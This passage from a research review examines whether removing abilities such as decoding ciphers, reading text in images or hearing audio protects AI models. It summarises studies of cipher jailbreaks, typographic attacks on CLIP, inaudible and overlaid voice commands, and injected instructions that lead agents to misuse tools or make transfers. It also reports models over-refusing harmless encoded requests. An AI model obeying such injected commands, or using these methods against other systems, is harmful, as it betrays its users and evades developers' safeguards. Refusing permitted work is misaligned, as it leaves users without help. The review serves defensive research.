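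The result fits poorly with Handa and colleagues' main conclusion, that models become easier to exploit as they become better at decoding. That pattern seems to hold within some families of models, but GPT-5 was the most capable model in the study and the hardest to attack. The open-weight gpt-oss-20b decoded layered messages about as well as GPT-5, yet attacks on it succeeded 38% to 72% of the time. Part of that difference comes from the scoring, because the automated judge often marked an answer as unsafe when the harmful material was only in the model's reasoning. Even so, two models that could read the same ciphers differed greatly in how often attacks on them succeeded.

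Reasoning may be one cause. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and it tends to write out coded messages in plain language as it does so. The request is then in a form that safety training covers. Rivasseau therefore ran the attacks with reasoning switched off, and recommends that developers make reasoning compulsory. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, was the company's first model that did not let customers turn reasoning off. If this explanation is right, decoding well helps protect a model, and removing that ability could leave it with only the rough understanding that made Llama 3.1 8B vulnerable.

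Reasoning doesn't guarantee safety, however. *Three Minds, One Legend* describes an attack that stacks several ciphers and adapts them to the model. It succeeded 85.6% of the time on o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, compared with 8% for GPT-5. The two figures are compatible because the attacks and the models both differ, but the GPT-5 figure may be low partly because of the limits of the ciphers that Handa and colleagues tried.

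A low attack success rate can also reveal little about how a model achieved it. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested four small open-weight models on 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. The models received each request twice, once in plain text and once with its letters replaced by lookalike characters and some added wording that announced an encoding. All four models decoded 88–98% of the altered text. The table shows the share of requests that each model refused.

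| Model | Harmful, plain | Harmless, plain | Harmful, altered | Harmless, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92% | 10% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 92% | 11% | 91% | 30% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 95% | 16% | 93% | 48% |
| Mistral 7B | 38% | 1% | 91% | 63% |

All four models would appear very safe on altered text if the test included only harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues instead measure the harm gap, which is the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the rate for harmless ones. For Llama, it falls from 0.92 − 0.10 = 0.82 in plain text to 0.99 − 0.99 = 0 in altered text, so the model refuses harmless requests as often as harmful ones. Much of this drop comes from the added wording. When the researchers kept that wording but left the letters unchanged, Llama still refused 83% of the harmless requests.

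A model that refuses 99% of harmless requests in some encoding is hardly more useful to an honest user than one that can't read the encoding. The refusals may also not extend to other encodings. When Zhang and colleagues used bold mathematical letters, which Llama and Tülu read perfectly, Llama refused only 59% of harmful requests and Tülu only 44%. Mismatched generalization therefore still occurred in 2026, at least in small models.

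They also tested whether more safety training would solve the problem. Tülu 3 is available at three successive stages of training, all built on the same base model. Between the first and last stages, the harm gap rose from 0.55 to 0.80 in plain text and from 0.20 to 0.46 with lookalike characters. Training helped with altered text about as much as with plain text, so the difference between them hardly changed, from 0.35 to 0.34. This is one training recipe on a small model, so it is weak evidence about the largest systems. But it shows that safety training can improve a model's judgement on encoded text without taking away its ability to read it.

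Mistral could not read the bold letters at all, and it refused all 200 requests. On a test with only harmful requests, these refusals would look like the result of perfect safety training.

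## Models made unable to read text in images

The third premise is that developers can separate an ability from what users need. Reading words in photographs tests this better than decoding Base64 does, because the skill depends partly on the vision encoder. Several research groups have tried to remove the skill from CLIP, the model that many encoders follow, and measured how much protection this gave and what else the encoders lost.

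### An apple labelled "iPad"

CLIP consists of two networks. One turns an image into a vector, and the other turns a piece of text into a vector of the same length. Training adjusts both networks so that an image and its own caption produce vectors pointing in nearly the same direction, while mismatched pairs point in different directions. CLIP scores the match between an image vector *u* and a text vector *v* by the cosine of the angle between them:

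cos(*u*, *v*) = *u*·*v* / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The score is 1 when the directions are identical and 0 when they are at right angles. To classify a photo, a user writes a caption for each possible answer, such as "an image of an apple", and picks the caption with the highest score. The user can change the list of answers without retraining the model, which is a large part of CLIP's appeal.

It also means that someone can mislead CLIP by writing a wrong answer on the object. *Disentangling visual and written concepts in CLIP* (Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau, 2022) describes the best-known case, from a 2021 study by Goh and colleagues. Sticking a sheet of paper with "iPad" written on it to an apple shifted CLIP's prediction away from the fruit and towards the word. Goh and colleagues also found single units inside CLIP that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

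Materzyńska and colleagues suggest that the confusion comes from the training data. Many photographs contain packaging, signs and labels, and the words on them often name the thing they are attached to. A network trained to match pictures with captions does better if it can read those words, so the confusion probably develops along with the ability to read.

Most of the experiments below use typographic attacks in which a misleading word appears in a picture. Defenses that work against misleading words may not work against commands in a picture, which are a different threat.

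### Taking spelling out of the vector

Materzyńska and colleagues first checked whether CLIP reads letters or only recognises the look of familiar words. They made pictures of 20,000 real words and 20,000 random strings of letters, and had CLIP match each picture to one of 20,000 possible texts. It was right for 76% of the real words and 62% of the random strings. CLIP had almost certainly never seen those strings in a photograph, so it must have a spelling skill that doesn't depend on knowing what a word means. That skill might be separable from the rest of vision.

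They then trained a matrix *W* that converts CLIP's vector of 512 numbers into one of 256. The training pushed *W* to give a photo the same vector with and without an added word, and to weaken any match between the altered photo and that word. A penalty, ‖I − *WW*ᵀ‖, kept *W* close to a plain projection, which drops some directions and leaves the others undistorted. Without the penalty, accuracy on ordinary photos was 13% instead of 50%.

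The projection removed nearly all of CLIP's ability to match pictures of text to the text itself. Its success rate fell from 76.3% to 1.4% for real words and from 61.9% to 0.1% for random strings. On 180 photographs of objects with misleading labels attached, its accuracy at naming the object rose from 49.4% to 77.2%. But its accuracy on ordinary photos from ImageNet, a standard collection for testing image classifiers, fell from 56.7% to 50.4%, a loss of about a ninth of its correct answers.

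### Finding the parts that read

The projection changes CLIP's output but not the network itself. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) identified the parts of the network that process text in images and switched them off. They did this in five open versions of CLIP, ranging in size from ViT-B to ViT-bigG.

These encoders cut an image into square patches and give each patch a vector. They add one more vector, the class token, which gathers information about the whole image as it passes through the layers. Its final value becomes CLIP's vector for the image. Each layer gathers this information through several small units called attention heads. Each head divides a total weight of 1 among the patches and the class token, then adds their contents, mixed in those proportions, to the class token.

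The researchers first looked for where in the network information about printed words appears. They took ImageNet-100, a set of photos of 100 kinds of object and animal, and printed the name of a wrong class on each photo. At every layer, they trained two probes, which are simple linear classifiers that take the class token at that layer as input. One was trained to identify the object and the other to identify the printed word. Accuracy on the object rose gradually from layer to layer, while accuracy on the word stayed low through the first half of the network, then rose abruptly and passed 99% by the last layer in all the models. The attention heads produced the rises, while the blocks of computation between them tended to lose information.

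To find out which heads were responsible, Hufe and colleagues added text to the bottom of 10,000 photos that had contained hardly any, so that they knew exactly which patches held writing. They gave each head *h* a typographic attention score:

*T*(*h*) = Σₓ [ *a*ₕ(text patches of *x*) / *a*ₕ(all patches of *x*) ].

Here *a*ₕ is the total attention that the head gives to a group of patches, and the sum runs over all the images *x*. Attention to the class token doesn't count. If a head puts 0.40 of its attention on the class token, 0.45 on patches with text and 0.15 on other patches, that image adds 0.45/0.60 = 0.75 to the head's score. In ViT-B, most heads showed no preference for text. A few scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all of them in the second half of the network. The probes' accuracy on words began to rise steeply only after the layers that contained these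 heads.

A head can give weight to a patch without passing on what it says, so a high score alone doesn't prove much. The next step was therefore a greedy search, which takes the heads one at a time in order of score and never goes back on a choice:

1. Switch off the next head on the list, along with those already chosen, and measure accuracy on attacked and on ordinary photos.
2. If accuracy on attacked photos hasn't improved, switch the head back on and go to the next one.
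3. If it has improved, keep the head off, unless accuracy on ordinary photos is now a full point below the original model's. In that case, stop.
4. Stop as well after ten heads in a row that don't help.

The search chose 8 of the 144 heads in ViT-B and 26 of the 576 in ViT-bigG. The largest share of heads chosen was 10.1%, in ViT-L. Switching off a head means replacing its contribution to the class token with zero. The method needs no retraining. It also leaves the patch vectors unchanged, which is important once a language model is attached.

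As a further check, the researchers manually shifted the chosen heads' attention. Moving it from the patches to the class token weakened the attacks, and moving it the other way strengthened them. This is good evidence that the misleading word affects CLIP's answer through these heads.

### Gains and losses

The table shows accuracy in percent. The attacked photos are from ImageNet-100, with a wrong class name printed on each. In the word test, the model was given a cropped photo of a word and had to pick that word from a short list.

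| Model | Attacked, original | Attacked, heads off | Attacked, text blurred | Words, original | Words, heads off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 46.9 | 66.8 | 68.5 | 55.5 | 25.0 |
| ViT-L | 51.9 | 72.2 | 75.1 | 65.8 | 35.5 |
| ViT-H | 54.1 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 63.5 | 51.3 |
| ViT-G | 46.7 | 68.8 | 79.6 | 65.1 | 51.4 |
| ViT-bigG | 61.9 | 78.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 | 54.5 |

Switching off the heads raised accuracy under attack by 17 to 22 points and repaired 60% to 73% of the damage, depending on the model. The search had used photos of the same type, but accuracy also rose by about 12 to 17 points on a different type, a set of 1,000 attack images with words on sticky notes. On ordinary photos, the loss of accuracy was always under 1 point for ImageNet-100, and the largest loss on any set was 1.7 points, for ViT-L on telling aircraft apart.

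So recognising objects and reading words are quite separable in CLIP, and to that extent the third premise holds. But the removal was far from complete. With a longer list of about 1,000 candidates, where guessing would almost never succeed, the altered models still recognised 11% to 29% of the words. Across the two lists, word recognition fell by between 8 and 30 points. The loss of reading is also a poor predictor of the gain in safety, since ViT-L lost 30 points on the short list and gained 20 under attack, while ViT-H lost 12 and gained 21.

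Comparing this with the earlier projection suggests a trade-off between removing a model's ability to read and preserving its accuracy on ordinary photos. Materzyńska and colleagues removed almost all of the spelling but lost 6 points on ordinary photos, while Hufe and colleagues removed about a third and lost almost nothing. This is only a hint, because the two groups used different versions of CLIP and different tests. Still, a search that stops when ordinary accuracy drops by a point will leave behind whatever reading ability is most entangled with the rest of vision.

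The most persuasive use is in medicine, with WhyLesionCLIP, a version of ViT-L that classifies photographs of skin lesions. Its accuracy on one melanoma test fell from 84.1% to 62.1% when Hufe and colleagues added misleading text to the photos. With the reading heads off, accuracy was 81.4% under attack and 84.4% on untouched photos, slightly better than before. On the other three sets of lesion photos, accuracy under attack recovered less, by 5 to 16 points. A model that classifies skin lesions has no obvious need to read, so its users would lose very little.

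Even in medicine, whether a model needs to read text depends on the task. The researchers found that a related X-ray model encodes text more strongly, perhaps because its training images often contain markers such as an "R". If the model uses that letter to identify the side of the body, removing its ability to read could cause mistakes.

### Blurring the words instead

At a reviewer's suggestion, Hufe and colleagues compared their method with a much simpler one. An ordinary text detector finds the writing in each image, a filter blurs those areas heavily, and an unmodified CLIP classifies the result. Blurring did better than switching off the heads at every model size, by 1.7 points on ViT-B and by 10.8 on ViT-G. It repaired 79% to 90% of the damage and changed accuracy on ordinary photos by at most 0.3 points. Combining the methods was generally no better than blurring alone.

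This is a serious problem for the case for removal. Blurring works better, probably because it erases the word before the image reaches the encoder, whereas switching off some heads leaves others that can still pass it on. A service that blurs all text also keeps the model from reading, but the developer can turn the filter off when a customer uploads a scanned form, without changing the model.

Hufe and colleagues reply that the filter has to run on every image, while their method needs no extra computation once the heads are off, and that blurring reveals nothing about how the model works. The first point could matter on a cheap device. The second justifies doing the research but not deploying the result. A better argument for removal might be that detectors miss some text. The comparison used words in three common typefaces printed onto photos, which are about as easy to detect as text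 gets, and it didn't include the photographs of sticky notes.

Another alternative, Azuma and Matsui's Defense-Prefix, adds a learned token before the class names in CLIP's text input and leaves the image and the encoder unchanged. On ViT-L, it beat Dyslexify by 22 points on one set of sticky-note photos and lost to it by 9 and 5 points on two others. None of these results shows that removing the ability to read text works clearly better than milder measures.

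The blur needs to be heavy. *QuISE* (Lu, Yin and Huang, 2026) tested changes to the misleading text in 600 images on two vision-language models. The models answered 57% of questions correctly under attack and 89% with no attack. Changes that left the words legible, such as a light blur, lower contrast or a new font, raised accuracy only to 65%. Changes that altered or removed the meaning raised it to 87%. *Reading Between the Pixels* (Balakrishnan, Mendapara and Garg, 2026) found a similar pattern with harmful requests placed in images. A moderate blur lowered the attack's success rate on Claude Sonnet 4.5 only from 18.0% to 14.9%, but a heavy one lowered it to 0.7%. Mistral Large 3 still complied with 27% of the heavily blurred requests, so a filter strong enough for one model may not be strong enough for another.

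### Editing the words

Blurring every word in an image would prevent an assistant from answering questions about menus and receipts. Lu and colleagues' own defence, QuISE, is designed to neutralise misleading text and leave useful text alone.

Given the photo of the apple labelled "iPad" and the question "What fruit is this?", the vision-language model first lists the text in the image and picks out any that might affect its answer. A text detector then locates that text. QuISE makes two copies of the photo, replacing "iPad" in each with a different word unrelated to the question or the picture. If the model gives the same answer for both copies, such as "an apple", QuISE uses that answer. If the answers differ, it uses the model's answer for the original photo. Users can therefore still ask what the label says, because the two copies give different answers and QuISE returns the model's reading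 of the original.

Lu and colleagues tested QuISE on 8,558 attacked images with each of four models. Accuracy rose from 47% to 78% on Qwen2.5-VL, and from 73% to 86% on GPT-4.1-mini, which was harder to fool. Across the four models, QuISE corrected 68% to 75% of the errors caused by the attacks and made at most 1.1% of the correct answers wrong. On about 9,000 ordinary questions that needed no reading, it made no correct answer wrong.

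On questions that did need reading, Qwen2.5-VL kept about 80% of its normal performance. The agreement rule accounts for much of this, since the model kept only 40% with one edited copy and no comparison. Deleting the suspect text gave slightly better protection, by 0.9 to 2.5 points, but retained far less reading performance. Losing a fifth of reading performance is still a lot for an assistant that handles documents. The method also needs several extra passes through the model for each question, and it was weakest against the strongest attacks, a set composed by a vision-language model, where InternVL3.5's accuracy rose from 4.5% to only 39%.

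QuISE requires the model to read the text in an image to tell which words might mislead it. A developer who removed the model's ability to read, as Dyslexify does, would lose this defence.

### Switching heads off only when they fire

Dyslexify turns off the same attention heads for every image, including images with no writing in them. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning the heads off only when they become unusually active, to reduce the side effects.

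They also find the heads without labelled photos, whereas Dyslexify's search needs a great many. They train a small network to break each head's output into many simple features, then collect the images that activate each feature most. The images for a Siamese cat feature look alike, while those for a lettering feature, such as a book cover, a watermark and a shop sign, have only the text in common. Heads whose features are activated by dissimilar images are therefore likely to be reading heads.

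For each chosen head, Liu and colleagues measure the size *φ* of its contribution to the class token. They work out the mean *μ* and standard deviation *σ* of that size on photos without text. For a new image, they suppress the head only if

(*φ* − *μ*) / *σ* > *θ*,

where *θ* is a threshold that they tune separately for each model. Hufe and colleagues had already seen that such a signal exists. One head in ViT-B put more of its attention on patches when an image contained writing, including the watermarks in supposedly text-free photos.

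The table gives average accuracy in percent over five sizes of CLIP, with Liu and colleagues' own rerun of Dyslexify.

| Method | Ordinary photos | Sticky-note attacks | Varied text styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5 | 45.6 | 57.7 |
| Dyslexify | 81.3 | 63.7 | 71.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, always off | 80.5 | 82.4 | 75.3 |
| Liu and colleagues, off only when active | 81.4 | 76.8 | 74.8 |

Conditional suppression gives less protection but does less harm to performance on ordinary photos. The improvement was greatest on ViT-bigG, where the loss fell from 3.3 points to 0.4.

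However, the threshold responds to any writing, not specifically to attacks. The researchers set it using photos without text, so a menu or a street sign would probably trigger it as easily as a misleading label. Their checks support this, since they found nearly the same heads in ViT-B with scrambled letters as with real words. Conditional suppression therefore spares images without text but probably still impairs reading where it would be useful. Liu and colleagues leave measuring that loss to future work.

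Neither group tested its method against an adaptive attack, meaning one designed with the defence in mind. Hufe and colleagues call such a test infeasible because adaptive attacks are usually built by following gradients, and printed words can't be adjusted smoothly. This argument isn't convincing, because an attacker can try many versions of a label and keep the ones that work, as people who attack language models do all the time. Liu and colleagues are more cautious, and warn that text which looks very different from ordinary print might get past their chosen heads. The gains reported so far are best read as protection against people who don't know about the defence.

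### Assistants that see every patch

People now mostly use assistants in which an encoder feeds a language model, rather than using CLIP directly as a classifier. Many of these assistants pass the vectors of individual image patches to the language model. Dyslexify changes only the class token, and Hufe and colleagues acknowledge that in systems such as LLaVA, an open vision-language model, the words can still reach the language model through the patches.

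Liu and colleagues tested a more drastic version on full vision-language models. They located reading heads in each model's encoder and zeroed their output for every patch. The models answered 3,166 multiple-choice questions about images at each of several levels of attack. Gemma 3 12B got 94.6% right with no misleading text and 49.9% right under the easiest attacks. Turning the heads off raised its score under those attacks to 52.3%, recovering about 2 of the 45 points lost. Qwen3-VL 8B improved from 74.1% to 75.8% on the same set, and the InternVL3.5 models hardly changed.

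In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe the gains in vision-language models as substantial, but the average gains for the seven models range from 0.01 to 1.73 points. In Gemma 3 12B, switching off the same number of randomly chosen heads worked just as well on the easy and medium attacks. The choice of heads mattered only on the hardest set, where switching off the selected ones produced 28 more correct answers out of 3,166. The group's previous method had done no better.

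The effect may be this small for at least two reasons. The language model may recover the words from patch vectors that already contain information about the letters from earlier layers, or these encoders may spread reading over many more heads than CLIP does. Liu and colleagues favour something like the second explanation for InternVL3.5, because two runs of their search chose largely different heads in its deepest layer, as might happen if there were no distinct group of reading heads.

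*Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* (2026) had more success at impairing reading, though its purpose was to model dyslexia, which researchers link to reduced activity in a brain region called the visual word form area. Honarmand and colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss technical university, used images from neuroscience experiments to find units in vision-language models that respond selectively to written words, then switched those units off. The models became worse at reading, but their general understanding of images and language remained intact. Honarmand compared this pattern to the one in people with dyslexia, according to EPFL's account of the work.

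This is the best evidence that the third premise can hold to some extent in a full vision-language model, but it is weaker evidence that the resulting model would be safe. The altered model had trouble with the sounds of words, as people with dyslexia do, but its handling of spelling did not change significantly. Most people with dyslexia can read a short sign, and a model with similar difficulties might well follow a short command in an image. In the cipher experiments, a small model that could decode few messages accurately still gave harmful answers to many encoded requests. A model that can partly read text in images could be vulnerable in the same way.

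Removing the ability to read text in images also takes more away from an assistant than from a classifier. CLIP never read text well, but *Reading ≠ Seeing* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that current vision-language models read text in images with near-perfect accuracy.

Models that read text in images better may also be harder to mislead with it. *SCAM* (2025) introduced a large set of photographed attacks and found that vision-language models built on larger language models were less easily misled by such text and understood it better. The weakness came largely from the vision encoder, and a stronger language model seems to have partly compensated for it. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (2026) describes an encoder that takes a written instruction along with the image, so the same network can represent either the text or the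 object. Telling it to ignore text made it more resistant to misleading labels without removing its ability to read.

### Attackers who can type

How much harm this prevents also depends on whether attackers need images. Balakrishnan and colleagues gave four models 1,000 harmful requests, first as typed text and then as pictures of the same text at twelve font sizes. These attacks are jailbreaks because the harmful requests come from the user, although the researchers call them prompt injections. The table shows how often each model complied with the typed requests and with the pictures at the font size that worked best against it.

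| Model | Typed | As an image |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.6% | 7.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 46.6% | 21.6% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 85.0% | 75.5% |
| Qwen3-VL 4B | 48.9% | 48.2% |

The researchers had turned off the cloud provider's own filters for the first three models, so the rates are higher than customers would normally see. For all four models, typing a request worked at least as well as sending it as an image, and for GPT-4o it worked almost five times as well. Someone who can type a request has little reason to send it as an image, so removing these models' ability to read text in images would barely slow down a jailbreaker.

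The comparison favours typing because the requests came from a collection of attacks written as text. Balakrishnan and colleagues cite earlier work in which attacks designed for images succeeded 82.5% of the time on a group of open models, and another study in which adding suitable images raised the success rate from 5% to 77%. Attacking through images may be easier than typing on models whose safety training covers text much better than pictures.

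Removing the ability to read text in images makes more sense when the attacker is a third party who cannot type to the model, such as someone who sticks a label on a parcel or puts up a sign in the street where the model's camera can see it. A system that only sorts parcels by shape doesn't need to read, so its developer could remove the ability without making the system much less useful. An assistant that browses the web is a less promising candidate, because anyone who can put a picture on a page can usually put ordinary text there too.

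## Hearing or reading a command without obeying it

The fourth premise is that no milder measure works as well as withholding. Audio is a demanding test of this premise because anyone within range of a microphone, or a video playing in the same room, can produce sounds that resemble the user's commands. A developer can limit what the system hears, or let it hear everything and train it to take orders only from its user.

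### Commands that people could not hear

Voice assistants had this problem before they ran on large language models. In *Hidden Voice Commands*, Carlini, Mishra and colleagues (2016) distorted spoken commands so that a phone could still interpret them but most people could not. Two phones using Google's speech recogniser correctly interpreted 60% of the distorted commands, compared with 85% of normal ones. Human listeners understood the distorted "OK Google" 22% of the time and "turn on airplane mode" 24% of the time, but they understood "call 911" 94% of the time.

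Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2017), in *DolphinAttack*, made voice commands inaudible by playing them above 20 kHz, roughly the upper limit of human hearing. The attack worked on nearly all of the 16 devices and seven recognition systems they tested, including Siri, Alexa and Google Now. The devices filtered out such high frequencies, but only after the microphone had picked up the sound. A microphone's output is not exactly proportional to the sound that reaches it, and this distortion can create a copy of the command at ordinary speech frequencies, which the filter lets through. The attack's range varied from 2 cm to 1.75 m, depending on the device.

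The most direct remedy is a microphone that does not respond to ultrasound. Zhang and colleagues noted that the iPhone 6 Plus already resisted the attack well for this reason. This is a very pure form of withholding, and users lose nothing because nobody speaks at those frequencies. Zhang and colleagues also trained a classifier to recognise the converted commands. It classified all 14 test recordings correctly, but that is too few to show much.

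Audible commands are harder to filter. Carlini and colleagues tried deleting a random share of each recording, on the theory that distorted commands are already barely intelligible to the recogniser. Deleting 8% reduced the share of distorted commands transcribed correctly from 42% to 27%, and lowered accuracy on normal speech by about 1%. Deleting 20% reduced that share to 7%, but lowered accuracy on normal speech by about 14%. A classifier caught 99.8% of the distorted commands and wrongly rejected 0.2% of normal ones, but it caught 69% of commands designed with full knowledge of the recogniser. Carlini and colleagues expected attackers to keep some advantage for as long as machines and people process speech differently.

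### When the language model receives the sound

The speech recognisers in those assistants passed on only the words. A model that takes in sound directly can also respond to tone, accent, background speech and changes in the signal too small for people to notice, which gives attackers more ways to manipulate it.

Even a plain spoken request can get past safety training that covers its typed form. In *Multilingual and Multi-Accent Jailbreaking of Audio LLMs* (2025), German jailbreaks succeeded 12.3% of the time as speech and 3.9% as text. The paper suggests the models lacked safety training on audio, which would be another case of mismatched generalization. English was an exception, with 2.0% for speech and 2.4% for text.

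*Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* (Feng, Li Liang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten open models on 100 spoken harmful requests. The models complied with 7% of the requests in plain speech. When each request was repeated in several voices, with different accents, emotions, ages, languages and speeds, at least one version succeeded for 46% of requests. Embedding the request in a story succeeded 38% of the time, and a transcript would preserve the story's words. An attacker restricted to stories would therefore have kept about 80% of the highest success rate, much as with Base64. The true share is probably higher, because the voice attack had several tries at each request.

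The milder measures in this experiment had drawbacks too. A warning in the system prompt cut the average success rate of the attacks from 24.5% to 6.4%, but the models then refused 46% of harmless requests, up from 17%. A separate filter on the input cut the average only to 16.5%, made almost no difference to the attack that varied the voice, and raised refusals of harmless requests to 31%.

Restricting what a model hears makes more sense against prompt injection, because an outsider may be able to reach the model only through sound. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Piggybacking on Perception*, used ten methods to overlay a user's speech with commands that people would find hard to hear or understand. In tests with simulated tools, 11 models followed the injected command 49% of the time on average, and Gemini 3 Pro did so 69% of the time.

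Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite followed the fewest injected commands, 27%, but it also completed only 42% of ordinary spoken tasks when there was no attack, compared with 93% for Gemini 3 Pro. Across the 11 models, the correlation between the two measures is about 0.8, so models that did better on spoken tasks tended to be more vulnerable. Qwen3-Omni-Flash is an exception. It completed 93.5% of ordinary tasks but followed only 45% of the injected commands. So models that understand speech about equally well can differ considerably in which speech they obey, and the milder remedy depends on that.

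*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes attacks in which an outside attacker alters a recording that a user later gives to an assistant, perhaps to have a meeting summarised. The changes resemble the natural echo of a room. Across 13 models, the attacks succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on average, depending on what the attacker wanted the model to do. The method requires the weights of the target model or a similar one, but recordings prepared on open models still made three commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral misuse their tools 41% to 65% of the time.

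One older model, SpeechGPT, was much harder to manipulate, with attack success rates of 15% to 42%. It represents all sound with a vocabulary of only 1,000 audio tokens, while some of the other models have more than 16,000. Chen and colleagues think this leaves an attacker too little room for fine adjustments. If they are right, a developer could get some protection by making a model represent sound more coarsely. However, one model is weak evidence, and a coarser representation would also lose detail that users want.

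Defences that relied on the model's own judgement did badly. Warning the model and showing it examples of attacks usually lowered the attacks' success rate by less than 7 percentage points. Asking it to check its answer against the user's request caught 28% of attacks, with false alarms on 4% of ordinary recordings. A detector that measured how the model divided its attention between the recording and the user's request caught 93% of attacks, but 69% when the attacker adapted to it.

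### What each restriction blocks

A developer who wants to limit a model's hearing has four main options. The last two leave the recording intact but restrict whose speech can count as a command.

| Restriction | What it blocks | What still gets through | What users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removing frequencies above speech | Inaudible commands | Commands at ordinary frequencies | Very little |
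| Passing on only a transcript | Most effects of tone and accent | Anything the recogniser writes down | Tone, emotion, music and other sounds |
| Obeying only an enrolled voice | Strangers' live commands | Cloned voices, and recordings the user supplies | Use by guests, and some of their own commands |
| Rejecting a second speaker | Many commands spoken over the user | Replays or good copies of the user's voice | Reliable use in busy rooms |

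The first restriction is worth having because ultrasound was the most successful of the ten methods Liu and colleagues tested, at 82%. It would not stop an attacker who could switch to audible sound, since the best audible method succeeded 76% of the time. The cut-off may also need to be below 20 kHz, because *Sirens' Whisper* (Ling, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used ordinary loudspeakers and frequencies near the limit of hearing to attack both systems that transcribe speech first and models that take sound directly.

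Transcribing speech first may sacrifice less than it seems to, because Billa found that some audio models rely mainly on the words anyway. But a command from a television can end up in the same transcript as the user's request, with nothing to show that someone else said it.

Transcribing a spoken command may make a model more likely to obey it. *Render Before Reading* describes a test in which two models received documents containing injected commands, either as text or as synthetic speech. GPT-Audio-Mini obeyed 27.3% of the commands as text and 1.3% as speech, and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus obeyed 50.5% as text and 15.8% as speech. Both models could still answer most questions about the spoken documents. A developer who transcribes a stranger's recording should therefore at least mark the transcript as untrusted.

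The transcriber also has to be trustworthy. In *You Are the Trigger* (2026), the experimenters tampered with two speech models to make them add a bank-transfer order to the transcript whenever a particular person spoke. All four agents that received these transcripts made harmful transfers.

Accepting commands only from an enrolled voice is an incomplete defence. Siri already did part of this in 2017, checking the owner's voice for the wake phrase but then taking commands from anyone. Carlini and colleagues noted that voice checks sometimes reject the owner, need training recordings from every member of a household, and can't work in a public kiosk for blind people. Voices could already be imitated then, and Liu and colleagues consider voice cloning a weakness of their own defence as well. The check also doesn't protect against commands in a recording that the enrolled user supplies. Because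 OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse to identify speakers by voice, a developer using such a model would need a separate program for the check.

Liu and colleagues' defence, which needs no enrolment, separates overlapping voices, compares them, and blocks the input if a second person seems to be saying something meaningful. It lowered the average success rate of the ten attacks from 49% to 14%. It wrongly blocked at most 1.5% of ordinary commands with background noise from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% with noise from a cafeteria and 35% with noise from a meeting. The researchers suggest asking the user to confirm in such cases, but users would soon tire of this in a meeting.

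### Ranking the sources of instructions

The milder remedy is to let the model perceive everything but obey only some of it. The usual scheme is an instruction hierarchy, which Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. The developer's software marks each piece of text to show whether it came from the developer, the user, the model itself or a tool such as a web browser. Training then teaches the model to give some sources priority over others. As Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) explain in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, the system prompt outranks the user, and the model should treat text from a web page as information, never as orders.

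OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how the company's models should behave, applies this idea to perception. By default, quoted text, attached files, tool outputs and multimodal data such as images have no authority, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. An assistant that follows this rule keeps answering in English when it sees a sign that reads "reply in French". If the user says "do what the sign says", the assistant may switch, because the instruction now comes from the user. When the rule works, the user can still use all of the model's abilities, whereas every form of withholding removes some.

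The rule is easier to apply to photographs than to audio. A model can treat any words in a photograph as part of the image, whoever wrote them. But a voice assistant has to obey some of the speech it hears, because its user's commands arrive as sound, often in the same recording as a television or a colleague's voice. It has to work out who is speaking before it can decide whose commands take priority.

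### Why models mistake who is speaking

Ye and colleagues argue that language models often mistake the source of text, even when it is clearly marked, because they infer the source from how the text sounds. They call this role confusion. To measure it, they put identical copies of ordinary web passages inside the markers for five roles: system prompt, user, the model's private reasoning, its answer and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because the words were the same in every role, the classifier could learn only from differences the markers caused.

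The researchers next took real messages from users, marked them as tool output, and applied the classifier. If the markers determined how the model represented the text, the probability of "user" should have dropped to nearly zero. In the four open models they tested, it was still 76% to 88%, and the probability of "tool" never exceeded 20%.

This measure also predicted which attacks would work. In 1,000 attempts, a web page contained a command for an agent to send a private file to a stranger. The success rate rose from 2% when the model represented the command as least like a user's to 70% when it represented it as most like one. Commands that resemble a user's might be persuasive for some other reason, so this correlation doesn't establish the cause.

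Another experiment by Ye and colleagues is better evidence. They added fake reasoning to harmful requests, written in the style of the target model's own private reasoning, and the attack succeeded 61% of the time. When they rephrased the reasoning in a different style but kept the same markers and logic, it succeeded 10% of the time. Even an absurd argument, that the request was allowed because of the colour of the user's shirt, worked about as well as a plausible one.

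If this is right, models that pass standard tests may have learned to recognise familiar attacks rather than to track where instructions come from. Developers would then have to anticipate each new kind of wording. The study covered only text, but the problem seems likely to be worse with audio. A background voice giving an order resembles a user giving one, and when both are in one recording, no marker separates them.

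*Render Before Reading* proposes a partial defence, which converts every untrusted document and web page into a picture of its text before the model receives it. The user's own instructions stay as text, and an attacker can't disguise the pictures as typed input. The defence relies on models following typed instructions more readily than pictured ones, which they probably do because developers mostly use typed examples to teach them to follow instructions. In Qwen3.5-9B, that training raised the rate of obedience to injected commands from 2% to 69% for text, but only from 0% to 5% for images.

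This protection is a by-product of current training, and further training can remove it. Fine-tuning three open models to follow harmless instructions in images raised the success rate of commands injected through images by 13 to 19 percentage points. Developers who train assistants to operate a computer from screenshots, or to respond naturally to speech, may weaken the protection without meaning to.

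### How reliably models disobey

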